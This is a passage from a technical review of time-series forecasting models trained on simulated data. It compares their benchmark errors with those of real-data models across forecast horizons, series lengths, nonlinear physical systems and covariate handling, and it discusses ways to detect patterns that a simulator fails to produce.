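The SarSim0 networks compare least favourably with Chronos at short horizons:

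| GIFT-Eval MASE | Short horizons (55) | Medium (21) | Long (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 0.801 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.768 | 1.041 | 1.040 |
| MOIRAI-Large | 0.807 | 0.961 | 0.985 |

Oreshkin and colleagues point out that most of the overlap with the real-data models' training data is in the short-horizon group, which includes all of M4. A gap remains without M4. On the other 49 short-horizon configurations, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.80 for PatchTST and 0.77 for Chronos-Base. Ten of those 49 come from datasets that Chronos trained on, so overlap could still explain some of the difference. Models may also learn something useful about the next few steps from real data that they do not learn from SarSim0.

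### Short histories

Models trained only on simulated data are weak on yearly series. Overlap cannot explain this weakness, because the networks they are compared with here were openly trained on the target dataset. All of GIFT-Eval's yearly and quarterly data come from M4, while its monthly data come from five datasets.

| GIFT-Eval MASE | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in M4 | 37 | 100 | 234 |
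| N-BEATS, each dataset | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.851 |
| PatchTST, each dataset | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| N-BEATS, SarSim0 | 0.944 | 0.800 | 0.746 |
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 0.989 | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.935 | 0.799 | 0.759 |

On yearly series, N-BEATS has a 19% higher error when trained on SarSim0 than on M4. The gap falls to 6% on quarterly series, and on monthly series the network trained on SarSim0 is 12% better.

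This is consistent with the prior mattering most when the context is short. A network trained on nearly 23,000 yearly economic series can learn how fast such series usually grow and how often growth continues. A few dozen values from one series contain little of this information, and SarSim0 was not designed to supply it. AutoARIMA also uses only one series at a time, and its scores are close to those of the simulation-trained N-BEATS in all three columns.

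The CRPS results are less consistent. On yearly data, PatchTST does better after training on M4 than on SarSim0 (0.853 against 0.998, where lower is better), but N-BEATS does slightly worse (0.977 against 0.963). The monthly column also mixes M4 with hospital, spare-parts, river-flow and birth data, so the columns differ in more than length.

The networks may instead have seen too few short contexts in training, though the test of TAFSUT's training contexts described earlier provides some evidence against this. When Si Salem and colleagues cut the share of examples with 64 to 255 past values from 25% to 10%, forecasts from only 128 past values did not get worse. Scaled quantile loss on the GIFT-Eval sample fell by 13.3%, and MASE on the fev-bench sample hardly changed. However, 128 values is more than three times the length of the average yearly series in M4.

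If the prior is the cause, a designer could add a generator for short economic series with realistic growth rates. Those rates would have to come from data other than M4, or M4 would no longer be a valid zero-shot test.

### How to look for gaps in a simulator

Accuracy scores show where forecasts are poor but not which patterns the simulator lacks. Oreshkin and colleagues looked for such patterns in the comparison with M4's monthly data mentioned earlier, which had five steps:

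1. They took 48,000 real windows of 60 months and 384,000 simulated windows of the same length, and standardised each one to remove its level and scale.
2. They placed all the windows on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar windows close together.
3. They fitted a local outlier factor model to the simulated points alone. This model compares how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are.
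4. They scored every real window with this model. A real window gets a bad score if it lies in a sparse area next to dense clusters of simulated windows.
5. They labelled the worst-scoring 5% as novel and plotted the 100 most extreme.

If a real window lies 0.5 units from its nearest simulated neighbours, and those neighbours are typically 0.1 units apart, the real window is about five times as isolated as they are.

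The researchers repeated the analysis with the full simulator instead of plain SARIMA series, and with a version of UMAP that better preserves density. The level shifts, isolated spikes and irregular calendar effects described earlier stood out in all four combinations of simulator and UMAP version. The double-seasonality and noise stages therefore don't fill these gaps, even though the noise stage can produce bursts.

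The 5% threshold would label 2,400 of the 48,000 windows as novel even if the simulator reproduced M4 perfectly. The number of novel windows therefore does not measure how well the simulator covers M4, and the useful result is the list of patterns.

The two-dimensional map also discards detail. Even a perfect match between windows would not guarantee good forecasts, because similar histories can have different futures. For example, over 60 steps, a random walk can look much like the process $y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. If the last value is 10, the best forecast ten steps ahead is 10 for the random walk and about 3.5 for the other process.

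Oreshkin and colleagues do not report whether their networks forecast the novel windows worse than the others, which would show how much the gaps matter. The monthly results suggest that the gaps reduce average accuracy only slightly, since N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 has the lowest monthly error of any method in the paper. One reason may be that some of these events are hard for any model to forecast. No model can predict a level shift after the context ends unless the context contains some sign of it. But if the shift is inside the context, a network that has seen such shifts in training can learn to ignore the values before it.

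Si Salem and colleagues made a similar map for TAFSUT. They used about 32,700 windows from each of GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, and equal numbers of simulated windows with matching history lengths. They mapped the network's internal representations instead of the raw values, so they could include windows of up to 8,000 steps. The simulated windows covered many of the same regions as the real ones, but some clusters of real windows extended beyond them.

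This method can miss differences between real series because its representations come from a network trained only on TAFSUT's simulations. The network may not have learned to distinguish patterns that the simulator never varied. Two real series that differ only in those patterns could then look alike on the map, and both could appear covered. Representations from a model trained on real data would be a useful check. Si Salem and colleagues do not break down TAFSUT's accuracy by field or sampling frequency, so it is unclear whether its errors are higher on the uncovered clusters.

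### Nonlinear systems

The SARIMA process at the core of SarSim0 is linear, so Oreshkin and colleagues tested their networks on four nonlinear systems from physics and ecology: a Duffing oscillator (a driven spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches), the Lorenz equations, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and a frictionless pendulum. For each system they simulated one trajectory of 20,000 steps and used the last 4,000 for testing. The table gives mean absolute errors.

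| | Duffing | Lorenz | Lotka–Volterra | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, SarSim0 | 0.550 | 5.7 | 0.014 | 0.445 |
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 0.550 | 5.6 | 0.004 | 0.366 |
| T5, SarSim0 | 0.510 | 5.8 | 0.003 | 0.672 |
| Chronos-Tiny | 0.581 | 5.5 | 0.026 | 1.100 |
| Chronos-Small | 0.432 | 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.250 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.487 | 5.1 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| Chronos-Large | 0.524 | 5.3 | 0.011 | 0.174 |
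| TimesFM | 0.564 | 6.1 | 0.006 | 0.533 |

On the first three systems, the networks trained on SarSim0 have errors in the same range as those of the models trained on real data, and two of these networks do best on Lotka–Volterra. On the pendulum, Chronos-Base is far ahead, with an error less than a fifth of PatchTST's.

Copying is a more likely explanation for this lead than training on real data, since TimesFM also trained on real data and does worse than PatchTST. A frictionless pendulum repeats the same motion, and Chronos, which converts values into tokens, tends to copy earlier stretches of the context. TimesFM and probably all three SarSim0 networks work with continuous values. Model size seems to matter too, since Chronos-Tiny also uses tokens but has the highest error of all.

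Each system was tested on only one trajectory, with no repeated runs, so a different starting angle could change the ranking. Being "comparable with real-data models" is also a weak standard here, because simple copying beat both Chronos and TimesFM in the context-parroting experiments. Oreshkin and colleagues did not include copying as a baseline.

### Simulating the right kind of system

If a general simulator is weak on physical systems, an alternative is to train on simulations of systems closer to the target. DynaMix, the forecaster trained on chaotic systems, is an example. In the parroting experiments, however, it had a higher mean absolute error than simple copying on both sets of real measurements, the heart recordings and the electronic circuits.

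These results do not rule out specialised simulators. DynaMix was trained on chaotic systems in general, not on models of hearts or those particular circuits, and the recordings also contain measurement noise. A fairer test would train a forecaster on simulations of one field's equations, with realistic noise and gaps added, and compare it with a general forecaster on new measurements from that field. The specialised forecaster's accuracy would depend on how well the equations describe the real system. General simulators can also be misspecified, but a specialised one has a narrower prior, so wrong equations could reduce accuracy more.

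### Weather, promotions and other outside variables

Many practical forecasts depend on information outside the series. A forecast of a shop's sales, for example, may need to account for a promotion that starts on Monday. TempoPFN and the networks trained on SarSim0 learn from one series at a time, so they cannot use such covariates.

fev-bench, where almost half the tasks include covariates, shows a possible cost. *TempoPFN* compares its model with TabPFN-TS, which can use covariates known in advance. TempoPFN has the higher average win rate on MASE (62.4% against 58.0%), but TabPFN-TS has the higher skill score (27.6% against 25.7%). This could happen if TempoPFN is slightly better on many tasks and TabPFN-TS is much better on a few where covariates are decisive, though the totals alone cannot confirm it.

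To learn about covariates, a network has to train on groups of related series, which the simulator has to supply. ApolloPFN (2026) trains on synthetic series that depend on outside variables, and TAFSUT has a separate covariate generator that draws from eight types of relationship. In some, the covariate and the target share a hidden cause. In others, the covariate affects the target after a delay, switches it on and off, or changes the size of its swings. Some covariates are irrelevant, so the network also has to learn when to ignore them.

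A simple delayed relationship has the form

$$y_t=(1-\alpha)\,b_t+\alpha\,x_{t-d},$$

where $b$ is the target's own movement, $x$ the covariate, $\alpha$ the strength of the effect and $d$ the delay. Let $\alpha=0.3$ and $d=2$, and suppose $b$ stays at 1. If the covariate was 0 yesterday and is 2 today, the target will be 0.7 tomorrow and 1.3 the day after. The value for the third day depends on tomorrow's covariate. The forecaster can calculate it only if that value is known in advance, as with a planned promotion, or if someone supplies a forecast of it, as with the weather.

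TAFSUT uses covariates through an adapter, a second network that takes the main network's quantiles, the history and the covariates, and adds a correction to the quantiles. The main network stays frozen. The adapter lowered MASE by 11.2% on fev-bench tasks with known future covariates, but by only 1.1% on those with past covariates alone. One reason, as the example shows, is that past values help only for as many steps as the delay lasts, unless the covariate is itself predictable.

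The adapter behind these gains was trained on real series, with only the relationships between target and covariates simulated, so the gains are not evidence for purely synthetic training. Si Salem and colleagues also trained an adapter entirely on synthetic data, but they don't report how much covariates improved its forecasts.

The average also depends noticeably on one task, weekly sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann, where the adapter cut the error by 51.6%. The average reduction on the other 29 tasks with known future covariates is about 9.3%. On GVAR, a set of macroeconomic series with past covariates only, the adapter raised the error.

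The adapter does seem to have learned something general from the simulated relationships. Si Salem and colleagues applied the same frozen adapter to the forecasts of seven other models, and the covariates lowered MASE by 6.1% to 10.3%. When they hid the covariates from the adapter, MASE stayed within 0.8% of each model's original score, so the improvement came from the covariates rather than the extra network. The adapter worked better than the built-in covariate handling of TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0, but worse than that of Chronos-2 and $t_0$.

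A simulated prior may still not capture how particular variables usually affect the target. In TAFSUT's delayed relationships, a covariate is as likely to lower the target as to raise it. If a shop plans a promotion and the context contains no earlier one, a network that had learned only this prior would have no basis for forecasting higher sales. Training on real retail data could teach it that such flags usually go with an increase. A designer could instead build that association into the simulator, but it would then be wrong for variables that usually have the opposite effect, such as a flag for roadworks outside the shop.
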